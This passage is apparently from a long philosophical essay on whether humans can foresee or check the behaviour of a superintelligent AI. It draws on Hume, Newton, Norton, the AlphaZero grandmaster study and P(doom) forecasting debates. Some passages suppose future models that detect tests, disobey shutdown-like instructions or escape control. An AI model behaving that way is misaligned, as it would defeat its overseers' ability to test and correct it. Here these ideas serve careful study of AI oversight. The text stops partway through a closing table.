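These limits let us predict some things that no superintelligence will do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought it ridiculous to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, because the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities. For example, we can be fairly sure that no mind will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. But such predictions are only as reliable as our physics. Chemists in 1850 would have said that lead could not be turned into gold by any means, and we now know that nuclear reactions can do it.

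### Wolpert on what we cannot imagine

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with whether there are things humans can never grasp than with what a superior mind will do. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) observes that high abstract intelligence has been extremely rare in the history of life, while eyes and immune defences are common. He thinks the simplest explanation is that its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits. The brain, for example, uses more energy per gram than almost any other organ. If "it is stupid to be smart", as he puts it, natural selection should have given our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to find food and get along with one another on the African savanna. It would be remarkable if this were also enough to understand the whole of physical reality.

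The difficulty for this argument is that people have discovered quantum theory, which did not help anyone survive on the savanna. Wolpert, who raises the problem himself, suggests that language, writing and other tools let people build on a small original endowment, each improvement helping to produce the next. He also suggests that the distance from the savanna to modern physics might be tiny compared with the distance that remains. Both suggestions may be true, but the first weakens his case. If a mind suited to gathering food could reach quantum theory with the help of tools, we cannot infer from its origins where it will have to stop.

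Wolpert's other argument uses Laplace's rule of succession. Every other species has been unable to understand some feature of reality, since none could have followed our science. He treats each species as a trial. If there have been a billion of them and all fell short, the rule gives a probability of 1,000,000,001/1,000,000,002 that the next one, ours, falls short as well, which leaves about a one in a billion chance that we can understand every feature of reality.

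Wolpert calls this argument crude, and the same reasoning would show that humans have almost certainly never written a book. No other species has written one, so the calculation again gives odds of about one in a billion. The calculation works only if the new case is like the old ones in the relevant way, and humans are plainly unlike other species in their capacity for abstract thought. Wolpert's conclusion could still be right. We know of some limits on human thought, such as the small number of items people can hold in mind at once, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first species to do science were capable of all of it. But these reasons give his conclusion much weaker support than odds of a billion to one would.

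The argument is also an induction from experience about something beyond it. So someone who accepts the argument can't also hold that experience tells us nothing about what surpasses us. Wolpert does not contradict himself, because he infers only that there are things we cannot grasp and does not say what they are like. Laplace similarly inferred life on Jupiter but declined to describe it.

Wolpert also argues from the theory of computation. One can define an endless series of imaginary computers, each of which can easily solve problems that are effectively impossible for those below it, because it has an "oracle" that supplies certain answers at once. However much we improved our minds, there would be possible minds higher in the series. This may be true, but the AI systems that people have built run on ordinary computers without oracles, and a person with enough paper and time could carry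 out every step. The difference in time and memory is enormous, as the Deep Blue example showed, but Wolpert's series describes a different kind of difference.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers some evidence on whether people can understand something more capable than they are. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people and to teach them to four current or former world champions.

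AlphaZero represents each position as thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for candidate concepts, which were combinations of these numbers that stayed higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected, or stayed lower where the plan was to avoid something. They tried to teach the candidates to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned them, and kept those that helped it with new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games capture the concept better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of those left.

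Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions chosen to illustrate three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
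| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Before the lesson, the best human players foresaw a quarter of a stronger player's moves, in positions chosen because even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. That is far from the precise and consistent prediction that Yampolskiy rules out, but much better than chance, since a chess position often has thirty or more legal moves. After the lesson, the players foresaw nearly half.

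It is less certain that the players learned the particular concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did no better on 3 and worse on 2.

In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, attacked with it, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square once the attack had drawn a pawn forward. The pawn's advance left the enemy king slightly exposed, which made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, although a world champion did not find the idea. But Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what this position had in common with others that illustrated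 the same concept. The player who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and so may have learned something that nobody has put into words.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but not beyond what they can grasp. This seems roughly right for the concepts in the experiment. The grandmasters seem to have learned from AlphaZero even though it could not explain anything, whereas Schopenhauer's higher being could teach us nothing however hard it tried. But the conclusion goes too far for AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, because the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so we cannot tell how much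 of the rest people could have learned.

### Checking a proof that nobody can follow

Checking a result, understanding it, and foreseeing it are three different things. Suppose the ten-million-line proof imagined earlier settles a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an AI wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need almost four months to finish the proof. The checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program can do this without any insight into prime numbers, however clever the proof is. People still have to check that the final theorem is the conjecture and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but this involves only a tiny part of the text.

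Understanding the proof would mean seeing why the conjecture is true. We cannot judge how hard that would be from the proof's length alone. A proof written for a computer spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, and someone might later find a version with only 50,000 lines. A person could read that version in about fourteen hours at a line a second, though nobody would understand it at that speed. Even a short proof can depend on an idea that is very hard to grasp.

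Suppose mathematicians already expected the conjecture to be true because computers had tested trillions of cases without finding an exception. They could then have predicted that an AI which settled the question would prove the conjecture rather than refute it. But they could not have foreseen the steps of the proof, since writing them out would have been a proof. The passenger on the way to the airport is in the same position, except that the passenger also knows roughly when the car will arrive.

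People can check a result that they did not foresee and do not yet understand, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a more capable AI. But they need an exact statement of what counts as correct. Mathematicians can write a conjecture in Lean before anyone knows how to prove it. If a hospital let a very capable AI plan its budget, a program could check that the sums added up and that no department exceeded its limit, but not that the plan was good for the patients, because nobody knows how to state that precisely enough.

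## The view that only observation can tell us how AI will behave

Someone who rejects Vinge's wall might still tell the forecaster and her colleague to stop arguing. On this view, people can understand a far more capable AI, but they will learn how it behaves by watching it, as they did with gunpowder, and argument will not tell them much before then. Empiricism is the general view that our knowledge of the world comes from experience, and David Hume is one of its best-known defenders.

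### Hume on where knowledge of causes comes from

Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that nobody can discover what a thing will cause by examining the idea of it. He illustrated this in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) with Adam, newly created and perfect at reasoning. Adam could not infer from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him, or from the light and warmth of a fire that it would burn him to ashes. An effect is a different event from its cause, so we can always imagine another effect without contradicting ourselves. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can imagine both stopping dead, or the first bouncing straight back. We expect the second ball to move because we have seen other collisions.

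Inference beyond past cases is still possible. In the same book Hume says that all reasoning about matters of fact rests on a kind of analogy, which is most conclusive when the new case is exactly like the old ones. A weaker likeness makes the inference weaker, though "still it has some force". For example, anatomists who had shown that blood circulates in a frog or a fish had good reason to presume that it circulates in every animal. Schopenhauer allowed no inference beyond possible experience. On Hume's account, evidence weakens gradually as the likeness does, so tests of today's AI models give us some evidence about a more capable model, but less the more it differs from them.

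But Hume gives no way to measure resemblance. We can learn a lot about a horse's circulation by studying a frog, but little about what the horse eats. Similarly, next year's AI model may have the same kind of hardware and training as this year's but be much better at detecting tests. To know which similarities matter for an AI's behaviour, we would already need to know a good deal about what causes that behaviour.

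### From a work to its maker

Hume discusses one superior mind, God's, directly in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*. He has a friend defend the Greek philosopher Epicurus with a rule about causes. If we know a cause only from its effects, we may not credit it with more than those effects require. When one pan of a balance rises with a ten-ounce body in it, the weight in the other pan must exceed ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it exceeds a hundred. A picture by Zeuxis shows that he could paint, but not that he could carve marble. Likewise, we can infer from the world at most that its maker was good enough to produce it as it is. Theologians who inferred that he would correct its injustices in an afterlife credited him with more goodness than the world shows.

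Hume then objects to his friend's argument. When we see a half-finished house among heaps of bricks and tools, we infer that builders are at work and will finish it. We also infer from a single footprint on a beach that there was a second foot. The friend answers that these inferences draw on much other experience of people. If we knew human beings only from that one house, we could not say what they would do next. God, he says, belongs to no species we have observed. He thinks people overlook this because they imagine what they would do in God's place, which is a mistake with a being "so different, and so much superior".

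People make the same mistake about AI when they say a superintelligence would obviously keep us as pets or leave us alone, because that is what they would do. The rest of the argument applies less well to AI, which is more like the half-finished house than like God. Engineers know an AI system from more than its outputs, since they chose its training and can compare it with many earlier models.

Even so, the point about Zeuxis is a useful warning that a system's test results may not predict how well it works in practice. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a program the company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

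In Part II of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the character Philo complains that our sample is too small. He says we have seen a tiny part of the universe for a short time, and nobody has watched a world form. Watching a hair grow, he adds, would not teach us how a man comes into being. His opponent Cleanthes objects that astronomers accept that the earth moves, though nobody had seen other earths move. Philo replies that we do have other earths, including the moon and Venus, and that Galileo took care to show how similar the moon is to the earth.

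Something that looks unique may turn out to have relatives, and it takes observation to find them. Today's AI models may be relatives of a superintelligence. But Philo would point out that nearly everything people know about large AI models comes from less than ten years of experience with a few companies' systems, which people could usually switch off.

### A Humean objection to armchair forecasts

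In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One entry argued that Hume's philosophy should make the funder's forecasters less confident. Its main example was an interview with Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Davidson said that after thinking about the arguments for a few years, he had come to find rapid progress to human-level AI plausible. He reasoned that the brain is a physical system, people have had computers for some seventy years, and training AI with far more computing power has worked very well, so it would not be surprising if machines could do what brains do within a few decades.

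The entry also criticised a starting point that Davidson used in a separate forecasting report. Davidson imagined someone who has lived in isolation since AI research began. Once a year this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built human-level AI yet. The entry likened this to Descartes meditating alone. It argued that the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect, so experience has to support it.

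This is partly unfair to Davidson. People learned about brains and computers by observation, and Hume could hardly object to reasoning from what they learned. The example of the isolated person is meant to test how much a few facts can show on their own, and Davidson listed as a weakness that it leaves out other evidence.

The entry is more convincing when it uses Hume's advice not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together". It repeats a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen about nine-part arguments for AI risk. If each of nine steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a nine-part argument that AI will be safe, and in both cases a different argument might lead to the same conclusion.

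The entry cited Anthropic's approach as its model of a better method. The company had written that nobody could survey the possible AI systems and their failures "from the armchair alone". It spread its research over easier and harder versions of the safety problem and planned to adjust as results came in. But Anthropic also wrote that some alarming problems might appear only in very advanced systems. That expectation cannot come only from observing systems that do not yet have those problems.

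One reader replied that the entry's advice to widen error bars also counts against very low estimates. If you think there is a 10 percent chance that you will one day have good evidence for a risk of 5 percent or more, your estimate today should be at least 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. To give a lower estimate, you must be fairly sure how the evidence will turn out, and an empiricist has little reason to be.

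Some people also apply empiricism to the AI itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, which would hold back even a superintelligence. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs only the premise that models keep getting more intelligent and will eventually pass humans. This reply does not tell us how much slow experiments would delay such a system. Pinker is probably right that they would delay it somewhat, since Adam would have needed to see something burn however clever he was. But a better reasoner can also learn more from old data, as Kepler did when he used Tycho Brahe's observations to work out the shape of Mars's orbit. Nobody has watched a superintelligence do science, so a consistent empiricist should not be too confident about how much better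 reasoning would help.

### Do the probabilities have any basis?

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. News outlets were soon widely reporting percentage estimates of the risk. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

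In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI have no sound basis. They use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk that AI makes humanity extinct. When they reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, but not to forecasting in general or to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

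Narayanan and Kapoor consider where a probability could come from. An insurer uses induction from a reference class, which is a set of past cases, and might take the accident rate from drivers in the same city. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20 percent or so. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They say this lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, which is close to Hume's view of analogy.

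A forecaster could instead deduce a probability from a theory. This works quite well for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some forecasters assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. This assumption is much less certain than the ones behind the asteroid estimates, and even if it were correct, we could not use it to work out whether anyone could control the system.

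This leaves personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Middle estimate | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasters with strong records | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

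In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary so much because we are clueless, though she thinks the forecasters with strong records are probably closer to the truth. Because the estimates vary so much, many of them must be badly wrong, but that is no reason to think the low ones are right.

A forecaster's record may not show how well she estimates the chances of rare events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a disaster has a true chance of one in a million and a forecaster says 1 percent, she will almost certainly score 0.01², or 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except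 that one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. We would need around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which of them was better.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue that exaggerated risks can go unnoticed. But the Brier score penalizes underestimates just as lightly. If the true chance is 1 percent and a forecaster says one in a million, her average penalty for the error is the same as for the reverse error. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes underestimates more severely, but only when the event happens, and after an extinction nobody would be left to calculate the score.

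Some forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by asking about smaller disasters. Harford describes one project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts by waiting. But an AI that loses a billion pounds through a careless error may be a poor guide to one that deliberately escapes control, whereas small asteroid impacts are a guide to large ones because they differ mainly in size.

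### Missing evidence and confident reassurance

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates should start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct. But anyone alive to count human extinctions will find none, however dangerous the world is. Counting deaths caused by AI has a similar problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this count would probably give a very low estimate of the risk, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about. A lack of past harm is evidence that AI is safe only if there have been conditions in which unsafe AI would have caused harm.

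An empiricist can answer that a lack of evidence does not make a risk probable either. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would believe them if they said there was an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. You would want to see their evidence, and they think a government also owes its citizens evidence when it restricts their freedom.

The same standard applies to reassurances about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are so unreliable. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their 2026 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, suggests that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. However, their argument about probabilities supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown the warnings to be right.

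They can reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants restrictions. That may be a good political principle, but it does not follow from empiricism. Governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and someone could ask the same of AI companies.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on unique events. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, and numbers make mistakes easier to find. One of the reply's own examples unintentionally illustrates this. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at about one in a million, but also sees a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that would raise it to one in a thousand. The cyberattack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a hundred thousand,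 so the first estimate was at least ten times too low, an error the word "negligible" would have hidden.

A forecaster can, however, give a range instead of a precise number. Suppose 95 of 100 tested models stopped when told to, and she is 90 percent sure that the next model will be like them in this respect. If it is not, she has no idea what it will do. The chance that it stops is then at least 85.5 percent (0.9 × 0.95) and at most 95.5 percent, which adds the full 10 percent chance that it is unlike them. For a far more capable system, she might be only 30 percent sure of the likeness, and the range would run from 28.5 to 98.5 percent. The test record would still provide some evidence, but less, as Hume held of any analogy when the likeness weakens.

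In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates likewise prefers a spread of possible risks to a single figure, because an average can mislead. If nine of ten equally likely models of the world give a risk of 0.1 percent and the other gives 50 percent, the average is about 5 percent, which matches none of the models.

The empiricist answers that the ends of a range can be guesses too. The forecaster's 30 percent did not come from any record. A range at least shows how little she knows, and it may be enough for some decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would be one example. In a comment, Englander reasonably adds that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

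### When nobody can afford to look first

Some outcomes leave no chance to learn from them. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They could not find out by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The first bomb test went ahead three years later.

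An empiricist can accept this case, because the calculation drew on what physicists had learned from experiments. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that we have no comparable theory for AI, which makes the problem worse. Without a theory, people can try systems in small steps, keeping each failure small enough to survive. That works if small trials would reveal that a system is dangerous, but whether they would is a question about systems that nobody has tried.

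By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had published a fuller answer with Rishi Bommasani, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* sorts views by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome all obstacles, while others want to protect existing institutions from change. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani think too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and they want to fill that gap.

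They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that their picture of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like this disrupts it. They want to test for this possibility. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the trials with better models. They also want society to become more resilient, so that it suffers less when other defences fail.

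People can start building resilience without an exact probability, but it helps only with disasters they can recover from. The trials could give warning of a change that nobody can predict from theory, if the change is slow enough. Trials every six months would probably detect AI automating AI research if the process took three years, but if it took three months, the whole change could happen between trials.

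## How science reasons from the observed to the unobserved

Scientists often reach conclusions about things that nobody has observed. Geologists hold that the Earth has a solid inner core about 5,000 kilometres down, although nobody has drilled deeper than about 12. Physicists hold that all electrons carry the same charge, although they have measured only a minute share of them. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, points out that no theory explains why electrons have the charge they do. Physicists believe they all share it because every reliable measurement has given the same result. Even an empiricist who wants to wait and see how AI behaves will usually accept these conclusions. Whatever justifies them might also support a conclusion about an AI that nobody has built.

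### Newton's third rule

Isaac Newton gave rules for reasoning about nature in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1687). The third, which he added in 1713, concerns qualities that "admit neither intension nor remission of degrees", meaning that nothing can strengthen or weaken them. If every body within reach of our experiments has such a quality, we should conclude that all bodies have it. For example, every stone and apple that anyone has handled takes up space, so rocks on the far side of the Moon do too.

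Newton's reason for the rule was that we learn the qualities of bodies only from experiments, and that nature is simple and "always consonant to itself". *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, by Biener, traces this confidence to Newton's belief that God made nature orderly. Someone who does not share that belief needs another reason to trust the rule.

Newton did not think the rule was infallible. His fourth rule is to treat the results of induction as true, or very nearly true, until new observations correct them, whatever rival hypotheses people can imagine. Biener describes how Roger Cotes, who edited the 1713 edition, challenged Newton on this. Newton held that the planets pull on the sun just as the sun pulls on them, because every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Cotes objected that people had established this law only for bodies in contact. For all anyone knew, he argued, an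 invisible hand might be pushing each planet towards the sun, and the reaction would then fall on the hand. Newton replied that no observation suggested such a hand. No induction would survive if an imagined exception were enough to defeat it.

The forecaster who expects a superintelligence to obey can't use this reply to dismiss a disobedient one as another invisible hand, because obedience doesn't meet the third rule's conditions. Some of the models she tested disobeyed, and engineers can make a model more or less obedient by changing its training. Newton left out qualities that can increase or decrease because a quality that can diminish might be missing altogether from untested bodies.

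### From whole bodies to their smallest parts

Newton also applied the rule to particles too small to see. Philosophers use the term "transduction", or "transdiction", for an inference from observed things to things that cannot be observed. Schopenhauer's ban does not cover Newton's inference, because the particles would still be in space and time. But the historian J. E. McGuire considered transduction even riskier than ordinary induction, since nobody can examine a few of the particles to check the conclusion.

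Belkind (2018), in *In defense of Newtonian induction*, argues that the third rule combines two inferences:

1. All observed bodies have a certain quality, and rearranging their parts does not change it. Therefore the smallest parts of observed bodies have it.
2. Therefore the smallest parts of all bodies have it.

A kilogram of lead, for example, weighs the same whether it is a ball, a sheet or a heap of filings, and half of it weighs half as much. Newton also found that pendulums of equal length keep the same time whether their bobs contain gold, wood or wheat, which shows that weight depends only on the quantity of matter. So it seems reasonable to think that an object's weight is the sum of the weights of its smallest parts. A clock also weighs the same after you take it to pieces, but it no longer tells the time, so we can't infer from a working clock that its smallest particles tell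 the time too.

Belkind thinks this answers part of Hume's doubt about induction. Hume pointed out that two loaves might look alike but differ in the "secret powers" that make bread nourishing. But if weight belongs to the smallest parts of matter, there is no hidden mechanism that could be present in one body and absent from another. This seems right, but the second inference still assumes that the smallest parts are alike everywhere. Belkind says nature would have to be capricious for some of them to have weight and others not, and Hume would agree but ask how we know that nature is not capricious.

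An AI's obedience, like a clock's timekeeping, comes from how its parts are arranged, whereas weight does not. The same computer chips can run an obedient program or a disobedient one, depending on how billions of stored numbers are arranged. Newton's rule therefore supports the conclusion that a superintelligence's hardware will have weight, but not any conclusion about whether the superintelligence will obey.

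### The Moon test

Newton's greatest success with this kind of reasoning was to show that gravity reaches the Moon. He wanted to know whether the force that keeps the Moon in its orbit is the same one that makes a stone fall. Nobody could drop a stone from the height of the Moon, so he compared the two by calculation. In *The Mathematical Principles* he takes the Earth's circumference to be 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres) and the Moon's distance to be 60 times the Earth's radius. The Moon goes round once in 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 39,343 minutes. The calculation then runs as follows:

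1. The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long as the Earth's circumference, or about 7.39 billion Paris feet. Dividing by 39,343 gives a speed of about 188,000 Paris feet a minute.
2. If no force acted on the Moon, it would move in a straight line. The distance it falls from that line in one minute is very nearly the square of the distance it travels, divided by the diameter of the orbit. This comes to 15.01 Paris feet, and a small correction for the sun's pull raises it to about 15 1/12.
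3. Suppose that the force weakens with the square of the distance. At the Earth's surface, 60 times closer to the centre, it would be 60 × 60, or 3,600, times as strong. A body there would fall 3,600 × 15 1/12 Paris feet in a minute.
4. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time. In one second, a sixtieth of a minute, it would fall 1/3,600 as far, which is 15 1/12 Paris feet again, or 4.9 metres.

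Christiaan Huygens had already used a pendulum in Paris to work out how far bodies fall in their first second. His answer was also about 15 1/12 Paris feet.

Newton concluded that the force holding the Moon in its orbit is the same force that makes stones fall. If a separate force held the Moon, he argued, it would also act on stones near the Earth, and the two forces together would make them fall 30 1/6 Paris feet in the first second, which they do not. The agreement is impressive because Newton had used the motions of the planets and of Jupiter's moons to find how quickly the force weakens with distance. He had not chosen the rate to make the numbers match, so the test could easily have failed.

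Newton later made the evidence look better than it was. Kollerstrom (1991), in *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'*, finds that the original calculation was accurate to about 0.4 percent. In 1713 Newton added a longer version, worked out to nine figures, which seemed to agree with the pendulum to about one part in 4,000. But he took the Moon to be about twice as heavy as it is, and he needed some questionable adjustments to reach that agreement.

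The Moon posed a more serious problem. The point of its orbit farthest from the Earth slowly moves round, and Newton's theory seemed to account for only half of this motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* notes that the discrepancy undercut the claim that an inverse-square force holds the Moon in its orbit. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity, but then did the calculation more carefully and found that the original law gave the right answer. So for about sixty years people had good reason to doubt a conclusion that turned out to be almost exactly right.

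### Particles that never wear out

Newton was much less successful when he reasoned that a body's hardness comes from the hardness of its parts, so the smallest particles of matter must be hard. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that God probably made these particles so hard "as never to wear or break in pieces".

We now know that atoms have parts, and that a body's hardness depends largely on how its atoms are joined. Diamond and graphite can both be pure carbon, yet diamond scratches almost everything and graphite rubs off on paper. At a smaller scale, it is unclear what "hard" would mean. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, describes matter there as an amalgam of waves and particles that is both and neither.

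Newton could have noticed that hardness does not satisfy his own rule. He wrote that all the bodies we perceive take up space, but only that an "abundance" of them are hard, and butter is soft. Hardness also comes in degrees, as blacksmiths knew from hardening steel by heating it and plunging it into water. On Belkind's account, hardness divides along with a body as weight does, but half a diamond is as hard as the whole, though it weighs half as much. Newton could explain butter's softness by supposing that its hard particles are only loosely joined, which was a reasonable guess, but his experiments had not established it.

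In *Cotes' Queries*, Biener and Smeenk offer a broader explanation of such mistakes. They argue that Newton used two kinds of argument from experience without noticing that one was less secure. The more secure kind tied exact measurements to a mathematical theory, as the Moon test did. The other started from general features of everyday experience, and the argument for hard particles seems to be an example. Forecasts about AI can have the same weakness. "Every intelligent creature we know looks after itself" sounds like a report of experience, but it does not specify what to measure or what result would prove it wrong.

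### Norton's material theory of induction

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that it was a mistake to look for a general rule like Newton's in the first place. Norton compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists publish an element's melting point after measuring a few samples, and infer that all other samples melt at the same temperature. Inferring the melting point of all wax from a few samples has exactly the same form, but it is a bad inference, because beeswax melts at about 63°C and some other waxes melt at higher temperatures. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wondered why a single case is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while in other inferences thousands of cases count for very little.

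Norton answers that the strength of an inference comes from facts about its subject. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of the same element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" names a family of different substances, and no similar fact holds for them. He calls this the material theory of induction because whether an inference is good depends on its matter rather than its form. In deduction, if all A are B and this is an A, then it is a B, whatever A and B are. But Norton holds that no rule of induction works everywhere in this way, a view he sums up as "All induction is local".

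His main argument is that for any inductive inference, one can describe a world in which it would regularly fail. For example, people who expected the future to be like the past would be repeatedly wrong in a world where the properties of things changed every night. Whether we live in such a world is a question of fact. So when an inference works, it does so because of some fact about the world, and that fact licenses it.

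Norton illustrates this with Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie had only tiny amounts of radium chloride, but she made a general claim about the form of its crystals. She could generalise from a few specks because scientists had learned over the previous century that a given substance generally crystallises in one characteristic form. She could still have been wrong, because some substances crystallise in several forms.

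He says the same of other supposedly universal methods. Preferring simpler theories is good advice only where background facts favour it, and a likeness between two things is evidence only when some fact makes it relevant. Background facts must also justify calculations with probabilities, which is why Laplace's rule suits a well-mixed urn but not Fermat's numbers.

The facts that license an induction usually hold only in general, so its conclusion remains uncertain. If all samples of an element had to melt at the same temperature, one measurement would prove the melting point of the rest, and the inference would be a deduction. Even when a licensing fact has no known exceptions, stating it shows where an error could lie. Someone who doubts the melting point of bismuth can ask whether all samples of an element really do melt at the same temperature.

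Another objection is that people often drew good inferences before they knew why their conclusions were true. Norton's own survey mentions that people preserved food with salt long before anyone had heard of micro-organisms. They must have relied on cruder facts, for instance that what keeps one piece of pork from rotting generally works for another. So a fact can license an inference without explaining why the pattern holds.

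The hardest question for Norton is how we know the licensing facts. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by testing samples of many elements, and that induction needed a licensing fact of its own. Norton accepts that licensing facts also need support from experience. In his later work he compares scientific knowledge to an arch whose stones hold one another up. This describes chemistry well, but Hume could still ask why we should trust the arch as a whole. The comparison also suggests why conclusions about AI are less secure. Chemists have many well-tested facts that support one another, while researchers have studied large AI models for only a few years.

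### Which fact would license a conclusion about more capable AI?

The forecaster generalises from the AI models she has tested, but "AI model" is more like "wax" than "bismuth". It covers programs that different companies build in different ways and for different purposes. Copies of a single model are more like bismuth. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the copies have the same stored numbers, and a test of one is good evidence about the others when they receive similar instructions. But a more capable successor is not a copy, so the forecaster needs some other fact to connect it with the models she has tested.

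Different conclusions need different facts:

| Conclusion about a more capable AI | Fact that would license it | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| It will use energy and give off heat | All working computers do | Very well |
| All its copies will have the tendencies of the one tested | Computers copy files almost perfectly | Very well, for similar instructions |
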